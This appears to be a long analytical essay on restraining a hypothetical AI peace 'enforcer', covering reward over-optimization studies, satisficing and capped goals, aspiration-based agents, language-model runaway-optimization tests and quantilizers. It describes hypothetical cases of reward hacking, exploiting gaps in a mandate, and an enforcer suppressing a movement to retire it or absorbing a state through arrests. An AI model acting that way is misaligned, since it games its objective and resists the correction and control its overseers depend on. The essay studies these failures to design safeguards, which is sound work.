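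Imagine an enforcer with 100 plans that are equally likely by default. Seventy-nine change nothing and have a score and true value of 0. Twenty help and have a score and true value of 1. The last exploits a gap in the text, with a score of 2 but a true value of −1. The best distribution under optimization pressure λ multiplies each plan's default probability by e^(λ × score), then rescales the results to sum to one. With no pressure, the average true value is 0.19. At a pressure of 1.5, it is about 0.37, because the twenty helpful plans together gain much more probability than the exploiting plan. At 3, the exploiting plan is about as likely as the twenty helpful plans combined, so the average is about zero. At 5, it is −0.76.

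Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats RLHF of language models as this kind of exponential reweighting. He finds that it improves results when the objective is stable and aligned, but can amplify the reward's errors when the reward is misaligned with true quality.

In the example, a little optimization pressure (a small λ) helps if score and true value covary positively across the default plans, meaning that plans with higher scores tend to be better. This is a much weaker requirement than a text without gaps. Drafters could also test it, because it concerns ordinary plans, which people can sample and judge. Testing on invented incidents is quite well suited to this question, though it would reveal little about a mandate's most extreme consequences.

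However, if the exploiting plan in the example were more than about nine times as bad as a helpful plan is good, the covariance would be negative, and even the slightest optimization pressure would make things worse. A much rarer plan could have the same effect if it were bad enough, and a test with too few samples would miss it.

Goldilocks' Law also proves only that some proxy works with some pressure. It does not make every text tolerable, and a mandate whose scores ran against its authors' wishes from the beginning would fail at any λ. The theorem gives no value for λ and no way to find one, and it guarantees no more than a tiny improvement over V₀. A barely useful enforcer might be acceptable in peacetime but wouldn't stop an invasion. Marklund and colleagues describe limiting capability as a way to reduce risk that also limits what an AI system can achieve, and they regard avoiding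 that limitation as an important open problem.

### Stopping early, and what it costs

A rule for when to stop exists for small reinforcement learning problems. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues ran simulations in four kinds of artificial environment, including grids that an agent crosses step by step and randomly generated networks of up to 512 states. For each, they made up a true reward and a series of proxies at different distances from it, then trained agents on the proxies under increasing optimization pressure and measured the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell from an earlier peak. That figure depends on the proxies and environments they chose, so it can't be used as an estimate for any real mandate, but it does show that the reversal is common but not inevitable in these settings.

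The explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. All the possible policies then form a solid shape with flat faces, like a many-sided room. Each reward is a direction in the room, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point in different directions but are less than a right angle apart, an agent that starts in the middle of the room and moves in the proxy's direction also gains true reward. When it reaches a wall, it can still increase its proxy score by sliding along the wall, but its new direction may lead away from the true reward. The same can happen at each further wall, where the agent has to turn again. The walls represent limits on what is possible, so true reward may start to fall once the agent has used up the easy improvements and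 has to trade one thing for another.

This picture leads to a stopping rule. After each turn, the agent's score rises more slowly per unit of distance travelled. The developer chooses θ as an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the rate of gain falls below sin(θ) times the rate from moving straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops once the rate falls below half the full rate. Until then, no reward within θ of the proxy can be falling.

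The rule prevented the reversal in every experiment, but on average it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment, which Karwowski and colleagues call somewhat surprising. The loss comes from the rule's caution in stopping the agent as soon as any single reward within the permitted angle could start to fall, even though most of the others would have kept rising. Losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

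If the drafters of clause A could justify a smaller angle, the enforcer could safely go further before stopping, so better drafting complements restraint. But someone has to estimate the angle, and Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the training data or expert judgments of the true reward. If the estimate is too high, the agent stops sooner than necessary. If it is too low, the rule may in the worst case give no protection at all. In their simulations the true reward was known, so they could measure the angle, but the signatories of a framework would have only their own conflicting views of what clause A is for.

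### Over-optimization in language models

Gao and colleagues ran the classic experiment on language models. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models, using either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

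The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. For best-of-N, the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), then declines gradually and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

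In the same study, larger reward models trained on more data gave higher peak quality and less over-optimization, which again suggests that improving the proxy and limiting pressure work together. A more capable language model (6 billion parameters against 1.2 billion) gained less from optimization and peaked at almost the same KL distance. This is weak evidence against the worry that capability alone makes gaps worse, since the comparison covers only two small models. A KL penalty worked like stopping earlier and didn't improve the trade-off between distance and quality, although this result may depend on the training settings.

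Gao and colleagues also warned that their formula might break down for systems that can manipulate the proxy deliberately. Their models were too weak to do this, but an AI enforcer would be able to.

Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. The type of formula first used for the reinforcement learning experiments fitted these methods too. The models tended to exploit length. Correcting for length patched this known gap while the optimization pressure stayed the same, and it did not cure the problem and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the usual mechanism, in which a high score goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimization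 then pushes the model towards outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), the most relevant recent experiment, trained a legal reasoning model with reinforcement learning on a proxy reward and tested it on held-out questions. Between the 15th and 45th training steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the model's answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

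This took very little optimization pressure. The KL in the training log was about 0.007 nats at the 45th step, compared with 3.6 for choosing the best of 100 answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different methods, and 84 questions is a small sample. The trained model also did badly on a proxy that must have been poor to begin with. Still, anyone who proposed a fixed KL limit for an enforcer because Gao's models had improved up to that point would have to explain why the enforcer would not behave like this model.

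### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* calls for a limit on optimization on the grounds that nobody can tell whether more of it will help or harm. The paper builds on recent mathematical work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, which compares the tail of the true goal with the tail of the error, meaning the gap between the goal and its proxy. Optimization remains useful if the goal has the heavier tail, but it becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier. A developer would need a mathematical description of the true goal to know which case applies, and nobody has one. The paper adds that the favourable case is unlikely for a general-purpose system, because errors can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves out. It concludes that developers should stop optimizing early enough to leave a safety margin,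 or restrict the model's capacity so that it can't be optimized beyond a certain point.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a safety margin has to be measured from a known point. If nobody knows whether the reversal comes at 2 nats or at 12, a limit of 5 could be well inside the safe region or far beyond it. If the breaking point can't be located, no particular limit is known to be safe. On its own, that is at least as good a reason not to build the enforcer as to build a restrained one. The mathematical results also describe what happens as selection becomes extreme, so little about moderate selection follows from them. In the heavy-tailed example above, the best of ten plans was a clear improvement even though the gain eventually vanished.

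A limit can be justified without finding the breaking point, though, if the drafters know enough about the default. Taking the best of N plans finds an exploiting plan with a probability of at most N times the share of such plans among ordinary drafts. Suppose reviewers examine 30,000 ordinary drafts and find no exploits. They can then be 95% confident that the share is below one in 10,000, so a planner that takes the best of 100 has at most about a 1% chance of even seeing one. Nobody has had to work out what the enforcer would do under extreme pressure. (Quantilizers rely on a similar bound.)

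This argument holds only if the reviewers can recognize an exploit and the drafts resemble those the enforcer will produce in a real crisis. Recognizing one may be hard, because a plan made up of arrests and court orders may look like ordinary law enforcement. A 1% risk per decision also adds up to an average of one exploit in every hundred decisions, so the limit would have to be much stricter for a system that makes thousands of decisions a year.

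Uncertainty about the breaking point is also a reason to stay well below the most plausible estimates of it, because stopping too soon is easier to recover from than going too far. Karwowski's agents lost part of their reward by stopping too soon, whereas going too far could lead to lock-in. This argument is weaker for an enforcer with determined opponents, since stopping too soon could mean losing a war, which may be just as hard to reverse.

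The signatories could try to raise the pressure gradually and stop when results began to get worse, but in the studies discussed here, finding that point required access to the true goal or a reliable limit on the proxy's error. Gao's smooth curves make the approach look feasible, but Gao had a gold model to consult. Karwowski's rule needed a valid angle. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a "hacking threshold" exists for certain kinds of best-of-N sampling. It reaches that threshold exactly in a toy example by adjusting how strongly the sampler favours high scores, but the researchers had chosen the true reward in that example themselves.

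People living under an enforcer would have partial access of this kind, because they can see how it treats them and complain. That would help with harms that grow slowly and in public, but less with sudden changes. Gao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which behaviour shifted abruptly as agents became more capable. It would also fail if the enforcer controlled what people learned about its work. And if the small neighbour had already been absorbed by the time anyone noticed the pattern in the arrests, lowering the pressure would not restore it.

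## Does a satisficing or capped goal restrain the enforcer?

A limit on how many plans the enforcer drafts is separate from the mandate, and someone has to choose the number. It would be simpler for clause A to state how much peace is enough, so that the enforcer stops once it achieves that much. Several wordings seem to do this, but they permit very different things.

### Three versions of clause A

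- Maximizing version: the enforcer shall achieve as many years without a large-scale attack as possible.
- Capped version: the enforcer scores 1 if no large-scale attack occurs this year and 0 otherwise, and shall seek the highest expected score.
- Threshold version: the enforcer may adopt any plan that gives at least a 95% chance of no large-scale attack this year.

The maximizing version always has another year to secure, and it can favor reckless gambles. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of producing a million peaceful years and otherwise leads to immediate war. Its expected score is 10,000, against 50 for a plan certain to produce fifty peaceful years. The capped version correctly ranks the safe plan higher, scoring it 1 and the gamble 0.01.

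In practice, though, no plan is certain to work. If a plan has probability p of preventing an attack, its expected score under the capped version is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which equals p. A plan with a 99.99% chance of success therefore beats one with a 99.9% chance. So although the enforcer no longer gains from extra peace, it still gains from being more certain of preventing an attack, and it can always become a little more certain.

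Suppose warnings and diplomacy leave a 4% risk of attack, and each further round of measures halves the remaining risk. Inspecting arms factories brings it down to 2%, reading ministers' messages to 1%, and so on. After ten rounds the risk is about 0.004%, but an eleventh would still raise the score, because the score doesn't penalize the measures themselves. The drafters could add a penalty, for example by deducting 0.001 for each round, in which case the enforcer would stop after five. But they would have to know which harms to penalize, and the score would still ignore any they missed.

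*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on keeping language-model agents on task, has a small-scale example of the same tendency. One agent in a team verifies answers and gives too much weight to accepting only those that are beyond doubt. The example illustrates how a search for certainty can crowd out the overall task, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

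Under the capped version, clause A also gives the enforcer no reason to prevent a second attack in the same year. If an attack occurs in March, the year's score is 0 whatever happens before January.

The threshold version removes the reward for extra certainty. A plan of warnings and diplomacy with a 96% chance of success is acceptable, and the enforcer gains nothing by improving on it. However, a plan with a 99.99% chance is acceptable too, including the plan to absorb the small neighbour through arrests and court orders. An enforcer that always adopted the surest plan it could find would comply with the threshold version perfectly. (It could also comply by building a maximizer to do the work, if that plan met the standard.)

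The enforcer's behavior then depends on how it comes up with plans. Suppose it drafts ordinary plans in random order and adopts the first that meets the standard. As before, one draft in 100,000 exploits a gap, and all of these meet the standard. If one draft in ten is an honest plan that also meets it, the chance of adopting an exploiting plan is about one in 10,000. If the standard is so demanding that only one draft in 100,000 is an honest plan that meets it, the chance rises to 50%, and if only one in a million is, to about 91%.

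A threshold therefore protects well when honest plans can easily meet it. This is a reason to set a modest standard, but a modest standard is hard to accept in a framework that is meant to last.

### How duration brings the pressure back

A 95% chance of peace each year means a large-scale attack in one year out of twenty, on average. If each year's risk is independent, the chance of fifty peaceful years in a row is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Few governments would give up their freedom to arm in return for that level of protection.

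If they want a 95% chance of peace over the whole period, the yearly standard has to rise.

| Period with a 95% chance of peace | Chance of peace needed each year | Yearly risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 10 years | 99.5% | about 1 in 200 |
| 50 years | 99.9% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 500 years | 99.99% | about 1 in 10,000 |

Any constant yearly risk of war, however small, eventually brings the chance of unbroken peace below 95%. An enforcer whose mandate and standard are both permanent would therefore have to keep reducing the risk, much as it would under the capped version.

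The figures assume that each year's risk is independent, which may make them too pessimistic. If a plan has a hidden flaw that either ruins it in the first year or never matters, its chance of lasting fifty years could be close to its chance of lasting one. But new leaders, weapons and grievances keep emerging, so some of the risk must be new each year.

A stricter standard also changes which plans qualify. A state that still governs itself could secretly rearm, so it poses some risk every year, while a state that no longer exists poses none. This risk adds up over a longer period, making honest plans more likely to fail the standard than plans that remove a possible attacker or target. The enforcer may then have few acceptable plans left that aren't extreme, even though its goal is still to meet a threshold rather than to maximize.

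The drafters could keep the yearly standard and accept the higher risk. That would make the enforcer short-sighted, since it could keep one year peaceful by letting an aggressor build up its forces for the next. Applying the standard to the time left before a fixed end date is a better compromise. After forty peaceful years of a fifty-year mandate, a 95% standard for the remaining ten would allow a yearly risk of about 1 in 200. If the standard always covered the next fifty years, the enforcer would always have to keep the yearly risk to about 1 in 1,000.

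### Clause B has no finishing point

Some tasks end. A system with a capped goal of painting a car pink might keep checking whether the car is really pink, but the owner can see that the job is done and switch the system off. Clause B lasts as long as clause A does, so the owner can never call the job finished.

Under a capped version of clause B, the enforcer scores 1 if it can still enforce at the end of the year. Even a movement to retire it with a one-in-a-million chance of success slightly lowers its expected score. Suppressing the movement would raise that expected score, unless doing so created a greater risk elsewhere.

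A threshold version restrains the enforcer only while the movement to retire it has little chance of succeeding. Suppose the enforcer must keep at least a 95% chance of remaining able to enforce. If its chance is already 99%, it meets the standard and can leave the marchers alone. But if the movement wins over most of the major powers and the chance of retirement reaches 20%, doing nothing gives the enforcer only an 80% chance, so every plan that meets the standard must weaken the movement.

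The drafters could fix this by counting lawful retirement as a success. That seems to work under the threshold version, though which retirements are lawful could still be disputed. Under the capped version, it could lead the enforcer to arrange its own retirement, because a retired enforcer can no longer fail and retiring might be the surest way to score 1. Under either version, this is another change to the text to close a gap that somebody has noticed.

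### Aiming for a range

The goal could also have an upper limit. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, a volunteer project on AI agents that pursue "aspirations". An aspiration is a constraint on the outcome, such as a requirement that the expected value of some quantity fall between two numbers. Unlike a satisficer, an agent with such a goal may not exceed the upper number.

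In its simplest form, the agent aims for one exact expected value. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Using a model of the world, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each situation and after each action.
2. It picks two candidate actions, one expected to give no more than the target and the other no less.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
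4. After seeing what happens, it sets a new target at the same relative position within the range that is now achievable, and repeats the process.

In one of the project's examples, a shopper can walk to a market, take a bus that has a two-thirds chance of arriving in time, or stay at home. At the market, the shopper can buy three apples or six. If the target is an average of one apple, the shopper can stay at home two-thirds of the time and otherwise walk there and buy three. If the target is 3.5 and the shopper takes the bus, the possible averages run from two to four apples, and 3.5 is three-quarters of the way up that range. If the bus arrives in time, the shopper adopts a new target of 5.25, which is three-quarters of the way from three to six. This makes up for the days when the bus is late, since two-thirds of 5.25 is 3.5.

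*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once, without adding them into a single score. Its example is an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges in any combination for at most one euro each. The quantities can also be the probabilities of events, so an enforcer could aim for at least a 95% chance of no attack and at most a 1% chance that any state loses its independence. The plan to absorb the small neighbour would then break the second limit, but only because someone had thought to include loss of independence.

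An upper limit on peace itself would exclude extreme plans without such a list. If the enforcer had to keep the chance of a peaceful year between 95% and 97%, the plan with a 99.99% chance would break the rule, but so would an honest plan with a 99% chance. A government seems unlikely to sign a treaty that requires the enforcer to preserve a 3% risk of war. Without the upper limit, the goal starts as an ordinary threshold, but Dima and colleagues point out that their agent's target range can still narrow as it works, so it avoids maximizing in more situations than a plain satisficer would.

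The guarantee is also about averages, which can hide extreme behaviour. In SatisfIA's example, an agent is told to restore the pre-industrial climate, measured by average global temperature. It could hit the target by choosing at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. An enforcer could likewise reach a 96% chance of peace by following a ruthless, almost infallible plan 96% of the time and doing nothing to stop an otherwise certain war the rest of the time.

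The project's algorithm tries to avoid this by choosing intermediate actions. Usually only one or a few policies will maximize a score, but many will meet an aspiration, so the agent can choose among them based on safety. Finding a good safety criterion has proved difficult. In another example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. Two simple rules against extreme actions were tried, both of which looked only one step ahead. One made the agent pick six apples on each of the first two days. The other made it pick nothing for four days and only two apples on the fifth, so it had to pick six on each of the last two days.

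Dima and colleagues propose more far-sighted criteria. One of them, "disordering potential", measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it failed internally or tried to cause disorder. Avoiding situations where this potential is high seems sensible for a household robot but suits an enforcer badly, because a system able to disarm any state on Earth has a very high disordering potential by design.

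They also recommend keeping some randomness in the choice, arguing that a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That is true only if harmful plans are rare among those that meet the aspiration. As with the threshold version, they may not be if the aspiration is demanding.

### What the guarantee covers

Dima and colleagues prove that their agent meets its aspiration if that is possible, and SatisfIA proves the same for the simpler version. The guarantee is narrow because both proofs assume that the agent has a correct model of the probabilities in its world, that the world has a finite number of states, and that the world never returns to an earlier state. (Including the time in each state's description satisfies the last condition.) An enforcer's model of world politics would be wrong in places, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far outside the range the outcome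 could then fall.

The calculation takes fairly little compute. The amount grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the world model, so a model of the world's governments would still need a lot. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long one preparatory stage takes, so they ran it on randomly generated tree-shaped environments with two actions per step. The number of rounds seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities in the aspiration. These experiments tested only speed, so they provide no evidence about whether the agents behave more safely than maximizers when the goal contains errors.

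An earlier version learned from experience instead of planning with a known model. *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning* reports promising preliminary results in multi-armed bandits, which are simple problems of choosing among options with unknown payoffs, but disappointing results in more complex settings. Heitzig then switched to planning, partly because the difficulties had more to do with the learning algorithms than with aspirations.

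SatisfIA also assumes that developers write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the world model, which rules out using a single large neural network to make the decisions. Language models don't meet this condition. Their developers can describe a bounded target in an instruction or reward it in training, but *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization guarantee some gap between the stated objective and what the trained model does. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether language models keep to bounded targets.

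### Do language models keep to bounded targets?

The most direct test is *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), which gave language models four simple control tasks. Its first version used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten trials of 100 steps on each task. At each step, the model received a few numbers describing the current state and the reward for its last action, then chose its next action.

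In one task, two models each had to keep a single quantity close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down. The reward fell if the quantity was too high or too low. Both models largely succeeded.

Both models did much worse with two independent quantities, each with its own target. They often began well and then drove one quantity far above its target, even though the falling reward showed that this was a mistake. One model began consuming more at each step than at the last. Sometimes a model stopped correcting random changes in the other quantity.

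Another task had two uncapped goals with diminishing returns, so the best strategy was to balance them. Without a hint to do so, both models frequently maximized one goal and ignored the other. An explicit hint improved the results a lot, although some trials still went wrong after a good start. In the remaining task, harvesting a renewable resource, one model took too little and the other too much, but neither used it up.

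This matters for an enforcer because its mandate would contain at least two goals, keeping the peace and preserving its own ability to enforce, and probably a third, protecting self-government. Setting a separate threshold for each goal is one of the more attractive proposals for restraint. The models in these tests could keep one number near a target, but they often lost control when they had to manage two, even though the tests lasted only 100 steps and included no opponent.

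The experiments can't show how often this would happen. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that logs of individual runs are more interesting than plots combining many runs, because the failures began at different steps and involved different goals, which averaging hides. That is reasonable for studying how the failures develop, but individual logs don't give a failure rate to compare with other models. The paper does report that some trials succeeded to the end, and that models usually didn't recover once they had gone wrong. Both models tested are also far behind the best systems of 2026.

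The cause is uncertain as well. Pihlakas and colleagues think the models may revert to unlimited maximization when confused, as if that were their default. They also suggest that a model may increasingly copy its own recent actions instead of following its instructions. A model that had consumed a little more at each of the last three steps would then do so again, without pursuing any goal. The context window, which holds the text a model can take into account, was far from full, so the models hadn't run out of room for their instructions. Copying would be dangerous in an enforcer too, but it would probably need a different remedy from a hidden tendency to maximize.

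Newer models have other problems knowing when to stop. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which players choose a goal and can abandon it when another becomes more worthwhile. People tend to keep a goal too long, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its goals much longer. It abandoned its first goal in only 10 of 40 runs, and never abandoned more than one goal in a run. The game tests persistence, not the ability to keep a quantity within a range. Still, an enforcer that kept following an acceptable plan after circumstances changed could fail its standard without ever trying too hard.

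To certify an enforcer for this kind of restraint, evaluators would first have to decide what to measure. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews research on agents that carry out long tasks and finds that current testing has no general criterion for whether an agent has drifted from its goal. This is difficult partly because a useful agent has to adapt its intermediate goals as conditions change, and acceptable adaptation can look a lot like drift.

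Training might produce better habits than instructions do. In December 2025, Three Laws, the research collective behind the control-task experiments, published an agenda for training AI systems on scores with diminishing returns, so that neglecting one goal lowers the score more than pushing another further can raise it. This could discourage an enforcer from trading all of the world's self-government for a little more peace. Such training wouldn't solve the problem with the capped version, because a slightly higher probability of success would still earn a slightly higher score.

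## Can the enforcer's choice of methods be limited instead?

A threshold protects well only if honest plans outnumber exploiting ones among those that meet it, and that depends largely on where the enforcer's plans come from. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, designed the quantilizer to control that source directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), announcing her work, describes it as a formal version of satisficing, in which the system picks a good action from a trusted supply of ordinary ones without seeking the best.

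### How a quantilizer chooses

The rule has four steps:

1. Take a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a group of experienced people, would take each possible action.
2. Rank the actions by score, which for an enforcer means the mandate's score.
3. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction, q.
4. Draw one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

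With a q of 0.1, the enforcer picks at random from the top tenth of ordinary behaviour. With a q of 1, it imitates the base, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions in the base. Developers could approximate the rule by training a language model to imitate trusted peacekeepers, having it draft 1,000 plans, and picking one of the best 100 at random. Because step 3 counts probability rather than the number of options, the enforcer can't make a plan more likely to be picked by inventing a thousand small variants of it.

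The kept actions have a total probability of q in the base and a total of 1 in the final draw. Each therefore becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest drop to zero. Multiplying each action's probability by the harm it does and adding up the results gives the guarantee:

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base

If the base has an expected harm of 0.001, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01 when q is 0.1, and at most 0.1 when q is 0.01. This holds for any harm that can be measured as zero or more, including lost lives, lost independence and harms nobody thought of when drafting the mandate.

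The limit also applies to every action, whereas a limit on KL divergence applies only to an average. Taking the best of ten drafts has the same tenfold limit but scores lower, landing on average at about the 91st percentile, compared with the 95th for a random draw from the top tenth. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

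### A quantilizer under clause A

Suppose a large state is massing troops on the border of its small neighbour, and the base describes what trusted peacekeepers would do about it. The figures below are invented.

| Response | Share of the base | Chance of a year without an attack | Share at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of concern | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| Mediation | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Sanctions and border monitors | 14% | 80% | 40% |
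| Peacekeepers on the border | 5% | 90% | 50% |
| Disabling the large state's weapons | 0.999% | 97% | 9.99% |
| Absorbing the neighbour through arrests and court orders | 0.001% | 99.99% | 0.01% |

The quantilizer raises the average chance of peace from 68% under the base to 87%. It would absorb the neighbour once in 10,000 times, whereas a maximizer would do so every time.

Suppose absorbing the neighbour does 100 units of harm, on a scale where a peaceful year is worth 1, and the other responses do none. Expected harm is then 0.001 under the base and 0.01 under the quantilizer. The quantilizer's figure is the highest the guarantee allows, because all the harm comes from the highest-scoring plan. If harm were unrelated to score, quantilizing would not increase it.

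The quantilizer never takes an action missing from the base, such as swaying a whole population with messages tailored to each person. In MIRI's medical example, an AI system told to cure cancer could lower cancer rates by giving people another fatal disease, but a base of ordinary medical research would make that plan extremely unlikely.

Everything in the base remains possible, though, and high-scoring actions become more likely. If the base came from records of how great powers have kept order near their borders, it would include coups and occupations. Suppose one response in twenty is a coup, and coups score higher than anything else. At a q of 0.1, the enforcer would stage a coup half the time. The guarantee would still hold, but it would be useless because it allows ten times the expected harm of a base that is already unacceptable. Very rare acts could also make the guarantee useless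 if they were harmful enough. If absorbing the neighbour led to permanent tyranny and did a harm of 100,000, the base's expected harm would be 1 and the quantilizer's 10, far more than a year of peace is worth.

Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Crisis diplomacy may well be like this, because one phone call can avert or start a war. Trusted diplomats might do much more good than harm overall, but a quantilizer could multiply the harm by ten without keeping all the good.

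### Where would the base come from?

Nobody has a record of a superhuman peacekeeper's ordinary actions, because no such peacekeeper has existed. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an analysis of agents that are part of the world they act in, raises the general form of this problem: where a trusted distribution would come from, how anyone would estimate its expected error, and how they would choose an acceptable level of risk.

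The human record is a natural starting point, but it is short. If historians found 300 comparable crises in which peacekeepers did nothing catastrophic, they could be 95% confident only that the rate of catastrophe was below about one in 100. At a q of 0.1, that would guarantee only that the enforcer's rate was no higher than about one in ten. A language model could produce far more drafts for reviewers to examine, but the reviewers would have to recognize a catastrophe from its description.

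An action that is ordinary for a human can also be dangerous when a superhuman system takes it. Diplomats routinely address parliaments, but an enforcer doing so might choose words that no audience could resist. If the base lists only "address the parliament", the enforcer can optimize the speech, and the guarantee doesn't cover that choice. The base would have to give probabilities for complete actions, down to the wording.

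Clause B needs a different base. Officials threatened with abolition often defend their own jobs, so a quantilizer that imitated them would select from their most effective lobbying. Officials who handed over power peacefully would be a better source. A uniform base, which gives every possible outcome the same weight, would avoid having to trust anyone, but it could make clause B more dangerous. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base among the decision rules it studies. A powerful agent can bring about more outcomes than a weak one, so a random choice among high-scoring outcomes will often favour keeping power.

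A trusted base might also leave out something the enforcer needs to do. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the enforcer destroys an invader's weapons without hurting anyone. No human commander has been able to do that to a major power, so a base taken from history would give it a probability of zero, and the quantilizer would never do it. If someone added it by hand at 1%, the quantilizer could choose it at most 10% of the time. In the table, the enforcer disables the weapons only about 10% of the time, even though that is the best honest response.

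Drafters can improve on this by making the base depend on the situation. Disabling weapons may be a rare response to troops massing on a border but a common one to tanks that have already crossed it. Once disabling weapons makes up a tenth of the base for tanks crossing the border, a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 will choose it every time, provided nothing scores higher. The signatories could build such a base by asking a panel what it would do with the enforcer's powers in many invented crises. But the panel members would be guessing about powers they had never used, and the base might contain no effective response to a kind of attack nobody had imagined.

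To choose q, the signatories need a reliable upper estimate of the baseline harm. If that estimate is 0.001 and they will tolerate 0.005, they can set q at 0.2. They would still be tempted to lower q later. *Embedded Agency* cautions that lowering it can appear to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

### Many small choices

MIRI says that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, which matters for an enforcer because it makes many decisions. At a q of 0.1, one draw can make an action up to ten times more likely than under the base distribution. Six separate draws can make a particular sequence of actions up to a million times more likely.

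Suppose the neighbour could be absorbed in six steps: an observer mission, a shared police database, joint patrols, some arrests, a court ruling and a merged border authority. At each stage, the next step makes up a tenth of the ordinary responses and scores higher than the rest. Peacekeepers following the base would complete all six steps once in a million times. The enforcer would complete them every time, even though a tenth of peacekeepers would have taken any given step.

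If the harms of separate decisions add up, separate draws are less of a problem. A thousand decisions, each with a baseline expected harm of 0.001, would have a total expected harm of 1 under the base distribution and at most 10 under the quantilizer. But in this example the danger comes from the combination of decisions, since a shared police database may be harmless until the arrests begin.

The enforcer could instead draw a complete plan, including how to respond to later events, from a base of complete plans. The plan would then be at most ten times as likely as under the base, however many steps it had. But that single factor of ten has to cover every step. If it is split equally among six steps, each action can be at most about 1.5 times as likely as under the base, which is like discarding the worst third of the options and choosing at random from the rest. Over a thousand decisions,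 the enforcer could discard only about the worst 0.2% of options each time, so it would hardly differ from the people it imitated. The enforcer would also need a trusted base of plans covering years of world politics.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilizing to the state an agent ends up in instead of to each action. In some states, the reward the agent observes is false. The agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above some level, then stays there. If the level is 0.9 and 5% of those states are corrupted and worthless, the average true reward is at least 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. A maximizer could settle in a corrupted state and earn no true reward. The guarantee is weak when the agent can spend only a small part of its time in high-reward states, though still better than an ordinary reward maximizer's. An enforcer would probably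 get only the weak guarantee, since it can't hold world politics in a state of its choosing.

### When quantilizing beats imitation and maximizing

If quantilizing loses so much of its advantage over a long period, the signatories might prefer an enforcer that simply imitates good peacekeepers. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when each approach has the best guarantee. Carey splits an action's true value into its score and a hidden part that the score misses. His main assumption is that the demonstrations in the base are adequate, meaning that their average hidden loss is at most k. Under this assumption, a teacher may leave a requirement out of the instructions but must then follow it when demonstrating the task.

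If the hidden part can only be a loss, a quantilizer's true value is at least

average score − k/q

In the table, with k at 0.001, imitation guarantees about 0.68. Quantilizing guarantees 0.86 at a q of 0.1 and about 0.9 at a q of 0.06. At a q of 0.001, the average score is higher, but the guarantee falls to −0.03 because the enforcer now absorbs the neighbour one time in a hundred. The maximizer's true value is about −99. Quantilizing therefore beats imitation and maximizing here, provided q isn't too small.

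The result changes if the score can also miss benefits. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good but its harm is limited, either imitation or maximizing has the best guarantee. If it can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee, because enormous hidden benefits can offset enormous hidden harms in the base's average, and a quantilizer might then select the harms and lose the benefits.

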